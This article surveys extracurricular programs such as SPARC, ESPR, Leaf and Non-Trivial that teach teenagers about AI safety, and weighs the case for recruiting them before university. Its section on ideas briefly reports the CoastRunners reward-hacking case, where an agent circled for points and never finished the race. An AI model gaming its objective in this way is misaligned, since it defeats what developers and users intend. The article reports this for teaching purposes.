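# Extracurricular programs that introduce high school students to AI safety

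## What the programs are and the ideas they teach

Since 2012, a small number of organizations have introduced teenagers to AI safety outside school, through camps, online courses, research fellowships and contests. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most participants are between 14 and 19, and most programs look for students who already do unusually well in mathematics, science or competitions. Many of the organizers come from effective altruism and the rationality community, two overlapping movements, and hope that some of their students will later work on the dangers of AI. The programs are the first stage of what people in those movements call a talent pipeline, the series of programs that takes someone from first learning about a field to working in it.

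Some of these programs also admit people younger or older than high school age. The Atlas Fellowship, a summer program in California that closed in 2023, took students from the age of 13. The Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), a camp in England, accepts people up to the age of 21. The Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp in California, is open to anyone who has not finished the first year of university, according to Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program*, but rarely takes students below eleventh grade.

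### Three kinds of program

A few programs are entirely about AI risk. Leaf, a nonprofit that runs online courses for teenagers, has offered one called Dilemmas and Dangers in AI. PAIR comes close but covers more than risk. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, students learn what goes on inside today's AI and compare it with mathematical accounts of human thinking, in classes on topics such as information theory and predictive processing (the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its own inputs).

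More often, AI risk is one of several subjects in a program on doing good or reasoning well. SPARC, Atlas and most of Leaf's courses fit this description, as does Non-Trivial, an online fellowship in which teenagers research global problems of their own choosing. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), SPARC's European offshoot, is harder to classify. The sessions in its *FAQ* range from cryptography and game theory to communication skills, so today it is a reasoning camp that includes AI. *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) had described it as "explicitly focused on AI risk".

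General AI programs mainly teach how AI works and how to build it, and some include ethics as one component. The University of Connecticut's camp has a typical setting. It runs on campus for five days in July 2026, from morning to late afternoon, and costs $250. Five faculty members and some doctoral students lead it (*AI Summer Camp for 9-12th Graders*, 2026). The camp may have little in common with SPARC apart from both being described as AI programs.

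### The ideas

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers choose an objective that a computer can measure, and training adjusts the system until it scores well, so they don't write out its behavior line by line. But a system can score well without doing what its developers intended. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that earning points would lead it to finish the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles to hit them, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average. People who worry about alignment think that a far more capable system could pursue a flawed objective in the real world just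 as persistently, and that its developers might not notice or might be unable to stop it. AI safety is a broader term that also covers misuse, such as a person asking a well-behaved system for help with a weapon, and governance, meaning the laws and institutions that constrain developers.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and students in these programs learn about all three. The *Non-Trivial* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, includes a prize-winning project on security standards for the most advanced AI models and another on where to put refuge bunkers after a nuclear war.

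Experts disagree about how large the risk from AI is. About a hundred specialists, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. It reported that some experts thought people were likely to lose control of AI systems, some thought this implausible, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it worth attention because the consequences would be so severe. Programs that teach AI risk are therefore teaching an open question.

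Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its adherents compare very different causes, such as malaria nets and pandemic prevention, by asking how big each problem is, how few people work on it and how much an extra person could achieve. One of their main tools is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so it ranks above a project that saves 5 for certain. Non-Trivial's first online course, in 2022, taught this way of reasoning to teenagers alongside lessons on donations and prejudice. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable can still rank it near the top, because the loss would be enormous and few people work on preventing it. Critics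 object that the probabilities are often guesses, and that if the imagined loss is large enough, almost any guess will make the cause rank highly.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The argument has three steps: future people matter as much as people alive now; there could be vastly more of them if humanity survives; and some actions today, above all preventing extinction, would change how their lives go or whether they live at all. Each step has its opponents. Some philosophers deny that anyone is wronged by never being born, and others accept the moral premises but doubt that anybody can foresee effects centuries away. Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are now in school. Still, the two have often been linked. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*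 (2024), Leaf's managing director counted students' engagement with effective altruism and longtermism as a success of the 2022 summer program.

The rationality community formed around blogs and workshops on reasoning, especially the website LessWrong. Its members study how people misjudge evidence and practice doing better, for instance by assigning probabilities to their predictions and later checking whether the things they called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. The community's link with AI predates all of the teenage programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had been warning about AI for years, found that people struggled to think clearly about the subject. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon volunteered to look for a solution in 2011, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,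 which Yudkowsky co-founded. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that holds reasoning workshops, grew out of that effort.

SPARC, which Salamon co-founded a year later, brought the same idea to teenagers. A former participant wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around CFAR started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA" and that its focus had since widened. Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, told Davey in 2018 that instructors teach the core ideas of effective altruism but "don't push the students to become EA". The camp held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk over the summers of 2016 and 2017. It also taught social skills and improvisation, because Zhang thought that winners of mathematics olympiads needed those more than further mathematics. In 2026 the organizers were still offering safety-oriented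 "AI literacy", along with estimation and causal inference, according to Manifund's donation appeal, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*.

People describe these camps differently depending on the audience. FABRIC, the Czech nonprofit that runs ESPR and PAIR, tells applicants that its programs are for students "looking to understand themselves and the world". *FABRIC general support*, published by Open Philanthropy, shows that this large American foundation classified its grant to FABRIC under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Neither description is false, but a parent who read only the first wouldn't learn why the foundation funded FABRIC.

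### A short chronology

- 2012: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang start SPARC in the United States. It has run every year since.
- 2016: EuroSPARC, a European camp on SPARC's model, takes place for the first time. It becomes ESPR in 2017, and since 2023 its organizers have used the name FABRIC for all their camps.
- 2016 to 2019: Students for High-Impact Charity brings effective altruism to students aged mainly 16 to 18 through interactive material, then suspends its outreach, as EA Forum's *Students for High-Impact Charity* records.
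- 2021: Leaf's first program, a residential course in October, has 16 students. Leaf tries online courses in 2023 and soon gives up residential ones.
- 2022 to 2023: The Atlas Fellowship brings 111 Fellows from 18 countries to California in its first summer and gives AI a special place in its second. Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) announces its closure.
- 2022 to 2023: Non-Trivial opens a website of short lessons in July 2022 and announces an eight-week fellowship in January 2023.
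- 2026: Non-Trivial's operations move under Leaf's legal entity, a US charity. The two keep separate programs.

The start date of Non-Trivial's fellowship is slightly uncertain. Its founder, Peter McIntyre, called it "our new Fellowship" in *Non-Trivial Fellowship* (January 2023), which suggests that the first cohort was that year. But his *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* (2024) counts 176 fellows "from 2022/2023", which may refer to the school year or include a small earlier round. Either way, the fellowship is less than five years old, and its first participants have only recently reached the age at which people start careers.

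Funding for these programs has changed often. Atlas's co-founder said it closed partly because of the funding climate, but also because results fell short of the original hopes and the staff wanted to work on AI safety directly.

### The camps of 2026

SPARC and its European relatives include camps that no longer run, but three had dates for summer 2026. SPARC was to meet from July 22 to August 1 at California State University East Bay. FABRIC announced in *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* that ESPR would run from July 26 to August 5 and PAIR from August 22 to September 1, both in Somerset, England. (PAIR's website still listed ESPR in the second half of August, which was right for 2025.) ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19. Students could apply to both English camps with one form but attend only one, and SPARC's dates overlapped with ESPR's.

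The Asian Spring Program on Rationality (ASPR), which FABRIC held in Taiwan in early 2024 and again in February 2025, did not run in 2026, according to its website. The remaining camp, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), is a joint venture of FABRIC and SPARC that alternates between Europe and the United States. *ASPR and WARP* describes FABRIC's plans for WARP and the first Taiwan camp. FABRIC lists a WARP edition in Oxford in March 2024 but none after that. WARP may still have run in 2025, since FABRIC's list might not include American editions. It probably did not run in 2026, when it would have been Europe's turn, because FABRIC listed only ESPR and PAIR that year.

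### How many teenagers take part

SPARC, ESPR and PAIR each expect about 30 students, or about 90 a year in total. After a decade of camps, FABRIC's alumni community has almost 400 people.

The online programs are much larger, but their figures are hard to compare because programs use "Finalist" differently. At Leaf in 2026, a Finalist is an applicant whom the staff accepted onto a selective course; everyone else may work through a course alone. At Non-Trivial in 2024, a Finalist was a participant in a less intensive program below the fellowship. McIntyre then renamed that lower program the Research Foundations Program. An Atlas Finalist got $1,000 and a book, but no place at the camp. "Fellow" is more consistent. At both Atlas and Non-Trivial it has meant someone in the main program, although Leaf also used it in 2024 for the participants it now calls Finalists.

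In 2026, Leaf had graduated 684 Finalists and Non-Trivial 125 Fellows by September. Leaf's Finalists came from two cohorts of online courses, with 320 students earning certificates in winter and 364 in summer. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* reports that a winter certificate took at least 25 hours of work. Lighter programs had over 1,500 more completions: 1,127 by people who took a Leaf course alone and 417 in Non-Trivial's Research Foundations Program. Some teenagers may be counted more than once, because these figures count completions and students from Leaf's winter courses could go straight on to Non-Trivial's spring program.

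The figure of 684 also covers all of Leaf's subjects, not only AI. When Leaf offered three courses in early 2024, the one on mathematics and morality drew five times as many applications as the one on AI. If teenagers' interests have not changed much since then, only a minority of the total spent a whole course on AI risk in 2026.

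## Deciding whether to start before university

Organizations that want more people to work on AI risk can approach them in high school or wait until university, where student groups already do much of this recruiting. Buck Shlegeris, who now heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued for starting in high school in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020). By then, many people in effective altruism had become pessimistic about outreach to teenagers because earlier school workshops had achieved so little. Shlegeris didn't think the students' age was the reason, because the workshops were short and took almost anyone, and he expected a few hours of talks to do just as little for a random group of undergraduates. He wanted people to compare a selective high school program lasting weeks or months with a student group at a top university.

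### Why earlier might be better

Most of the benefits that Shlegeris listed come from timing. A 16-year-old who learns about AI risk can still choose a degree with it in mind, while someone who hears about it in the last year of an unrelated degree may have to retrain. Teenagers have more free time, especially between school and university, and fewer organizations compete for their attention. However, one reply pointed out that the students selective programs want are often extremely busy outside the summer. Shlegeris also thought that people who learn good reasoning techniques young might become better at them because they practice for longer.

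He also suggested that teenagers might be easier to persuade, because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. That would help with recruiting, but it should also worry organizers, because teenagers who accept weaker speakers probably accept weaker arguments too. This is one reason some people object to recruiting minors at all.

Some adults wish they had started sooner. At a small workshop of fairly new longtermists, Shlegeris asked who had heard of effective altruism before they were 18, and about two-thirds raised their hands. Most of the others he had asked wished they had heard of it by that age. A 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people who were doing longtermist work, or might do it, got similar answers. On average, they said the best age to have first heard of these ideas was about 16, and many explained that they would have chosen their studies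 differently. Only five wished they had heard later.

All of these respondents stayed in the field, though, and a teenager who found the ideas boring or upsetting would probably not be in the survey ten years later. People also tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were. The answers are decent evidence that early contact suits the kind of person who ends up in this work, but much weaker evidence about the average applicant to a summer camp.

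### What the critics said

Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the research organization Rethink Priorities, replied to Shlegeris that the hardest part would be keeping students interested through university. School recruits have about four years of study before they do any direct work, and their values may drift in that time. Ben Todd, who co-founded the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, added that an organizer can talk to an undergraduate about concrete next steps, such as a job at a particular organization or a move to a city where many people work on these problems, whereas a school student first has to find a group at university. Todd would therefore make the university groups good before sending anyone to them.

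The route into AI safety can take years, as it did for Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes his account. Nanda discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through fan fiction at 14 and attended ESPR at 17 or 18. At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year made AI safety seem like a real career, but he still nearly accepted a job at a trading firm before trying three research internships. He lists both ESPR and the Cambridge group as important influences. A camp whose students go on to universities without such a group should expect fewer of them to continue into AI safety.

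Hurford's second objection was that typical "good students" work hard to make authority figures like them, so they may endorse effective altruism, even enthusiastically, without believing it very strongly. Organizers would then overestimate the program's success, and some of what later looks like drift would be students dropping a view they had never really held. This is a problem for programs that rely on feedback forms, since students who want to please their instructors will presumably also try to please them in their feedback.

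Todd also doubted that advisers have much to tell people of this age. The best advice for a 16-year-old is roughly to aim for a prestigious university, prefer quantitative subjects because they keep options open, and do internships or interesting projects, and ambitious teenagers hear this anyway. Advisers have more to tell adults who are choosing a charity or a problem to work on. Todd thinks some of those options are more than 100 times better than others by the person's own values, and that few people know this.

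One commenter suggested advice that teenagers might not already get: take philosophy at school, study economics instead of pure science, and recognize that one extra doctor makes less difference than most people suppose. Todd agreed that the point about doctors was less familiar but thought the rest was already fairly widely available. He disagreed about economics, because mathematics and physics graduates can go on to a doctorate in economics but economics graduates can't go on to one in mathematics or physics, and the commenter came round to his view. The exchange matters to organizers because two well-informed adults could easily have sent the same student to different degrees.

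The degree argument gives fairly modest support for starting early. Hurford thought that planning a degree was among the best reasons to start early, but in hindsight he wasn't sure what he would have done differently. Todd conceded that four more years to think and learn about the world's problems would be useful. Shlegeris himself worried that the extra years could do harm. For instance, a student might stop doing mathematics for fun because AI safety seemed more important, and become a worse thinker as a result.

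A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bergal's post raised an objection that applies to recruiting people of any age, which is that some recruits will go on to make AI more powerful. Another commenter answered with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 researchers work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and a program adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, which favors safety even though half of the recruits work on capabilities. That only helps if the ratio is what matters, and faster AI development could still be worse even with a better ratio.

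A participant from MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, wrote that its alumni work in safety roles eight times as often as in capabilities roles. That ratio may not hold for teenagers at a camp, who, unlike MATS applicants, have not already chosen safety.

### Putting a price on the delay

Shlegeris supposed that work on these problems loses 10 percent of its value with each year of delay, because people working now can do more good per hour than people working later. A 14-year-old will start work about four years after an 18-year-old, so recruiting the 14-year-old is worth only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, as much. To break even, a program has to recruit 14-year-olds for about a third less. Shlegeris thought a saving of 35 percent was plausible, which would just cover the loss, but he had no cost figures to support it.

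The result depends heavily on the annual rate and the student's age. The table gives the value of a younger recruit as a share of an 18-year-old recruit's value.

| Value lost per year of delay | Recruit aged 17 | Recruit aged 16 | Recruit aged 14 | Saving needed at age 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 8% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 34% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 41% | 59% |
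| 30% | 70% | 49% | 24% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 94% |

Age 14 is close to the worst case, since most students at SPARC and ESPR are at least 16. At Shlegeris's rate, the discount for a typical camper is 10 to 20 percent, compared with a third for a 14-year-old. At 30 percent a year, reaching even a 16-year-old is worth only half as much as reaching a new undergraduate, so the age limit becomes one of an organizer's most important choices.

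The calculation leaves out Hurford's drift. If 15 percent of recruits lost interest each year between 14 and 18, the 66 percent would fall to 34 percent, and the program would have to be about two-thirds cheaper. If the early start also made those who stayed 20 percent more effective, the figure would rise to 41 percent. The 15 and 20 percent figures are made up, but an organizer who wants to use the calculation needs to know how many students stay, because a plausible dropout rate matters about as much as the discount.

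The discount applies when a funder is choosing between a 14-year-old and a different person who is 18 today, but not when the choice is between reaching a student now and reaching the same student at university, because that student would start work in the same year either way. The second choice depends on whether early contact makes the student more likely to enter the field, or better at the work, than later contact would. For a student who would have joined a university group anyway, the benefit of an early program is only what it adds beyond that group.

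Such students may be fairly common. Leaf and Non-Trivial report in *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026) that more than half of the alumni who told them where they study are at Ivy League universities or others in the world's top ten. Shlegeris noted that many of the biggest effective altruism groups are at top universities. So the students selective programs most want are also the ones someone else is most likely to reach a few years later.

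### When committed people actually started

Two-thirds of the people at the workshop indicated by a show of hands that they had heard of effective altruism by 18, which was very unusual. In the replies to Shlegeris, Todd questioned that result using the 2019 EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities, which asks people in the movement when they got involved and how engaged they are on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents who rated their engagement 5 had first heard of effective altruism at a median age of 22 and a mean age of 24. Fewer than 5 percent of all respondents had heard of it before they were 18, and even that figure is probably slightly too high, because the analysts had to work out ages from the years people reported.

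Average engagement peaked among people who got involved at about 20. Those who joined between 15 and 18 were substantially more engaged than those who joined at 40. Todd first wrote that people who joined at 18 were no more engaged than those who joined at 40, but Eli Rose went through the data and found a mistake. Todd corrected his comment and said that the result favored outreach to young people.

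David Moss, who did the original analysis, also compared people who joined at school age with those who joined at university age. Engagement changed gradually with joining age on both sides of 20. People who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, and those who joined at 17 were similar to those who joined at 22 or 23. Respondents who joined at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, more like people who joined in their late twenties or thirties, but there were so few of them that the estimates are rough.

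Later waves gave similar results. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that people first got involved at a median age of 24 and a mean age of 26, and engagement was again highest among those who joined at about 20. In the 2024 wave, which had about 2,000 respondents, the median was still 24 and the mean was 26.7. Recent joiners had started at about 28 on average, compared with 25 for early joiners. If school programs are bringing in many people, they have not yet lowered the average age.

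The survey can't show whether joining at a particular age makes people more or less committed. People choose whether to answer it, and those who have left the movement mostly don't. If teenage recruits leave more often than others, the survey misses most of those who left and makes starting young look better than it is. Most respondents who started at 16 also did so before the large online programs existed. Many presumably found the ideas by themselves, and a teenager who reads philosophy blogs unprompted may have little in common with one who applies for a free course.

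Moss checked whether people who join young appear less involved only because they are still young when they take the survey and haven't had time to get involved. But when he grouped respondents by the year they joined, no group peaked below 20, even though the early groups included people who had joined as teenagers and were by then well into their twenties. He took this as some evidence that the age of joining itself matters. The movement may also have served teenagers badly at the start, and they never caught up, though he couldn't see how that would work. Todd added that engagement is only a proxy for useful work, and that valuable career changes would be a better measure.

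Open Philanthropy asked more directly about influences in 2023. Bergal reports that 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named the four biggest influences on their careers without choosing from a list. A quarter named a university group. Seven people named ESPR and six named the Atlas Fellowship, about 2 percent each. University groups reach many more students than a camp with 30 places, so these figures don't show which does more per student or per dollar.

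The sample has other problems, most of which Bergal acknowledges. Her team found respondents partly through organizations that run such programs, and respondents may have been more willing to mention programs that the foundation funded. The influences they reported date mainly from 2020 to 2022. Someone who mentioned Atlas may not have been a student there, since one of the people whose careers Bergal describes had taught there.

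### If transformative AI comes soon

Many people in AI safety expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, within a decade or much less. Short "timelines", as they call these forecasts, weaken the case for recruiting teenagers. The table above can show by how much if its annual rate is treated as the chance that AI makes a newcomer's work useless in a given year. At 10 percent a year, there are even odds of this happening within six or seven years, and at 30 percent, within two.

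A student who was 14 in 2026 will finish a four-year degree in about 2034. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that useful work will run out, the chance that some remains by then is 0.7^8, or about 6 percent. For a new undergraduate with four years to go, it is 24 percent. A funder who believed these figures would look for people who can start now.

How much a forecast favors recruiting undergraduates over high school students depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives after the undergraduates can contribute but before the high school students can. If it arrives before either group graduates, recruiting either comes too late. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 therefore has a strong reason to recruit professionals, but a rather weak one to prefer first-year undergraduates to 17-year-olds.

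Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* debated this in March 2026. One, who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. This commenter would already put less effort into the early stages of the pipeline. Bergal, whose job is to fund the pipeline, partly agreed. She wrote that timelines "bite somewhat" on work with high school students, but that older recruits often do useful work within a year, including some still at university.

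Another commenter replied that high school students sometimes manage it in under a year too. Leaf and Non-Trivial list alumni who have joined AI safety research programs and some who have written AI legislation that became state law. Both organizations are only a few years old, so these alumni can't have taken a decade to get there. But they are the most successful students from a very selective intake, and the lists don't show how long after the program each achievement came. A few students can get results quickly, and a program that counts on quick results should choose its students and design its teaching accordingly.

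Others disputed the assumption that newcomers matter only as researchers. One commenter on Bergal's post thought that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what could be done about it, which doesn't take years of research training. The commenter also argued that capable newcomers would use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. The response was that people who can't contribute to research struggle to find mentors and collaborators, and that a newcomer who only manages AI agents could soon lose the job to another agent. But a defender of the original argument agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications. A program that expects short timelines therefore has some reason to teach writing and policy alongside machine learning.

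A commenter also argued for starting now because they expected donations from Anthropic's staff and growing public concern to bring much more funding into AI safety very soon. Good people and projects would then be scarcer than money, and people take time to train. This argument supports university programs more than high school ones, because university students will be ready sooner.

Funders have not agreed on whether to start before university. Bergal's examples of projects she would like to see include retreats for university students and programs for mid-career professionals, but none specifically for schools. Leaf and Non-Trivial have obtained several years of funding, with Carina Initiatives as the main donor, and plan to admit 1,600 students to their main programs in the next year. Funding programs on that scale makes sense if there is a fair chance that human work on AI risk will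 still matter in the 2030s, or if the programs are worth running for some other reason.

### If the aim is not a career

These calculations all assume that the benefit comes years later, when a former student does useful work. A commenter on Shlegeris's post questioned that assumption. A teenager who never joins effective altruism might still learn that some charities achieve far more than others, or that it's worth asking what would happen if someone else took the job, and one such idea might be enough to justify the time. Todd described his approach as giving people information that helps them make better decisions "by their own lights". Another commenter wrote that ESPR had stopped trying to maximize the number of students who end up in the movement.

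A program with this aim can ignore most of the discount, because students benefit as soon as they understand something new. Drift also matters less, because students who later change their minds can still reason better for having attended. Short timelines may even strengthen the case for starting before university, because if AI is about to change teenagers' lives, they have reason to learn about it whether or not they will ever work on it.

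A donor might pay several thousand dollars per student for a small chance of one more safety researcher, but hardly anyone would pay that much to improve a student's understanding of AI when an online course could reach far more people for the same money. An organizer who mainly wants students to understand AI better should probably start with an inexpensive program, and should be ready to tell a funder who asks about careers that the program isn't meant to lead to them.

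## Choosing a format: camp, online course, research fellowship or school workshop

Residential camps give each student the most time and school workshops the least, with online courses and research fellowships in between. A camp can host 30 students for ten days, while a workshop can teach about as many in an hour. Camps also cost far more per student than the other formats and need many more staff.

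### Residential camps

Camp days are long. In ESPR's published example, students meet over breakfast at nine to comment on the day before, and then have three classes. The first is on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which students use to work out how much a positive medical test should worry them. After lunch they go on a walk to look for things they can't explain, such as a discolored patch on a wall, and then have a class on misleading statistics. From five o'clock they run their own sessions, which have ranged from Ultimate Frisbee to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. They give short talks after dinner and go stargazing at ten, with optional mathematics at midnight.

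A student who did everything would spend about 11 hours a day on the program, or about 100 hours over nine full days. Few do, because the classes are optional and students need sleep.

SPARC works in much the same way. Its page *Student life* describes three morning seminars, afternoon electives and activities, and an evening guest speaker. Instructors teach groups of six to eight, mostly through discussion, and two days of the camp have no classes. The camp now lasts ten or eleven days. When Davey wrote about it in 2018, it lasted two weeks and took 30 to 35 students. The year before, a former student who had joined the staff suggested making half of the classes optional, and they stayed full. The founders thought that conversations after class often did more for students than the class itself, so they scheduled one-on-one time and group discussions.

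Optional classes are worth copying because instructors quickly learn from attendance which ones students value. At a small camp, though, some students will go to a class because their friends are going.

Students also organize many activities themselves. At ESPR they control the agenda on the last day. SPARC's appeal on Manifund lists a zip line that students built to carry food between two buildings, and what it calls the largest origami dragon in the world. In *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, Owen Shen, who attended the 2016 camp and joined the staff a year later, says the 2017 camp should have let students organize more. The activities he rated most highly included a round of two-minute talks on any subject and one in which students went around London persuading companies to do them favors.

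Atlas ran a small camp many times instead of one large camp. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of Atlas's tax filings, lists five 11-day sessions in 2022 with between 8 and 31 students each. The summary gives a total of 106 students, while Atlas reports 111. For 2023, Atlas offered up to 100 places in groups of similar size. It planned two summer sessions, with two more in November and December if enough strong students applied. Everyone took a core program and chose from electives, including one on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Afterwards, Fellows could join eight-week projects that other Fellows had set up, such as modeling infectious diseases with a professor's help.

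### What a camp offers that a video call does not

Former ESPR students consistently tell the organizers that the other students and the atmosphere mattered more than the classes. In *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, the organizers agree that a lot of the value comes from being around peers and older people who want to understand the world. At a camp, a student who leaves a class unconvinced can argue with the instructor over lunch and with friends late at night, whereas a video call usually ends when the hour is up.

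Evan Chen gives a more specific reason in *Things SPARC*. He attended SPARC twice, returned as a counselor in 2015, and found it very hard to reflect on how to live unless other people were doing the same. At the camp he could see how others went about it and try out ideas on them. (He warned in 2018 that the camp had changed a lot since his time.) Another former participant wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that they already knew many of the ideas from LessWrong, but found discussing them with people their own age a different experience. Some students told Atlas Fellowship after its first summer that adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time.

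All of these people chose to go to a camp and most loved it, so they can't tell an organizer how much they would have got from a good online program. The closeness they valued also makes it harder to disagree with the group. Still, many of them mention the other students, so a camp with a packed timetable and no free evenings would probably waste most of its advantage.

A camp can fail even when everyone enjoys it. In 2017, ESPR's students kept saying they had no idea how to explain the camp to their families, which Shen thought might be a bad sign. The classes covered machine learning, cryptocurrencies, effective altruism and salsa, and nobody had told students to pick out what was useful to them. He guessed that about two-thirds of the students took away something lasting. About six got a lot out of the material on rationality and effective altruism, and most of them already knew the ideas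 before the camp.

Shen wanted students to get involved in effective altruism, while some of the other staff wanted them to play with many ideas. Because the mission statement was vague, the staff didn't notice this disagreement until the camp had begun. Nobody had clearly defined the jobs either, so people who volunteered for one task soon had several more, and some came to resent it. An organizer can avoid much of this by having the staff agree on the camp's purpose, and on who does what, before the students arrive.

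ESPR and PAIR now have about a dozen staff each for 30 students. Boise State University's *Youth-Serving Program Staff Ratios* (2023) cites the American Camp Association's guideline of one adult for every ten overnight participants aged 15 to 17, so three people would be enough for supervision alone. The others are there to teach, run activities and talk to students. According to ESPR, instructors leave their normal lives for two weeks. That comes to about 24 weeks of work, or most of a working week per student, not counting the time spent planning classes and reading applications.

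### Online courses

Leaf's courses take much less of everyone's time. They last five weeks and take students about five hours a week. Students work through lessons alone, do problem sheets and a project, listen to guest speakers, and join a weekly discussion call. In 2024 each call had about five students and a facilitator. Leaf recruits facilitators from top universities, including some former Leaf students, and pays them for a few hours a week. It also offers a free self-paced version of its AI course, with 59 lessons and 6.5 hours of video.

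An online course fits around school, and a student who dislikes it can leave without having to travel home. But because leaving is so easy, many students stop participating without ever deciding to quit. In the cohort before winter 2026, a quarter of Leaf's students submitted between one and three of the five activities and then stopped. That share fell to 8 percent in the winter cohort, which the staff attribute largely to clearer messages and smoother handling of students' work.

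The calls and deadlines probably help too. Anyone who applies to Leaf can take a course alone, and in winter 2026 about 3,460 applicants did not get a place on the full course. Only 657 people finished a course alone, equivalent to 19 percent of those applicants, while 87 percent of students on the full course finished. The comparison isn't fair, since Leaf chose the full-course students partly for their drive, and a rejected applicant may not want to start a course alone. Even so, an organizer who puts lessons online without calls should expect most people not to finish.

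Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf at the time, guessed that its last residential program, the Changemakers Fellowship of 2023, was only about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one. A follow-up study after three months found less change than he had hoped for. The program had looked like Leaf's strongest beforehand, because it had 755 applicants, up from 174 the year before, and Harris had made several changes that he hoped would help students more.

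Meanwhile, Harris had been trying short online programs because they were cheap. Students on one of them reported changing their university and career plans about as often as Changemakers students had. He had raised money to teach that course in person over a weekend, but moved it online after student feedback suggested that meeting in person wouldn't attract enough extra interest to justify the cost. In early 2024, three online courses drew 1,563 applications, twice as many as Changemakers. Part of the difference came from a better website and a former student's TikTok video, which got 100,000 views.

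Harris had good reasons to stop, but his results are weaker evidence about camps in general, because they come from one program that, by his own estimate, did worse than Leaf's previous one. A different camp might have done better. Leaf's experience mainly shows that an organizer with a disappointing camp should try a cheap online version before spending another year improving the camp.

Expanding internationally was harder for Leaf than moving online. Before winter 2026, it took only students in the UK. It then accepted students from more than 30 countries, but the share who took up their places fell from 92 to 84 percent. Leaf had accepted about 437 students, so roughly 34 more would have enrolled at the old rate. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* attributes the drop to time zones, which also reduced attendance at calls for some courses. A call at 4 p.m. in London in February starts at 9:30 p.m.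 in Delhi and 1 a.m. in Tokyo.

For its next cohort, Leaf required students to be available for live sessions in the afternoon or evening, UK or US time, according to *Leaf Summer 2026*. This helps fill the live sessions but rules out many students in Asia and Australia, and an organizer who wants to reach them will probably need facilitators who live there. A higher completion rate partly offset the drop in enrollment. About 73 percent of the students Leaf accepted in winter earned a certificate, compared with about 63 percent in the previous cohort.

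### Research fellowships

In a research fellowship, students choose a problem and try to make progress on it. Non-Trivial divides the work into two stages. According to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, the first stage lasts four weeks and uses weekly worksheets, research guides, introductory calls and Discord discussions. Students think about what they value, compare global problems, learn the basics of research and plan a career.

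Non-Trivial then chooses Fellows from this group for an eight-week summer program. Borderless' *Research Fellows Program* lists the steps: find a project, study the problem in depth, refine the idea, build a proof of concept, improve it and present it. Fellows work alone or in a team, and a facilitator mentors them individually. In 2026, 532 students got into the first stage and 137 into the second.

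The fellowship ends with public presentations called Demo Days. For August 2026, Non-Trivial's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* invited outside experts to help score the projects and choose the winners of several $10,000 scholarships. Eight other awards were for work on particular topics, and their sponsors included METR, an organization that tests what advanced AI systems can do. Past projects have included a forecasting model for dengue fever and a psychological scale that measures how openly people look for the truth.

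The fellowship's timing has changed since 2023. The first one McIntyre announced, for students in the EU and the UK, was scheduled for the school year. A commenter pointed out that universities there often demand very high grades, so applicants might have no time to spare. The 2026 fellowship ran from June to August.

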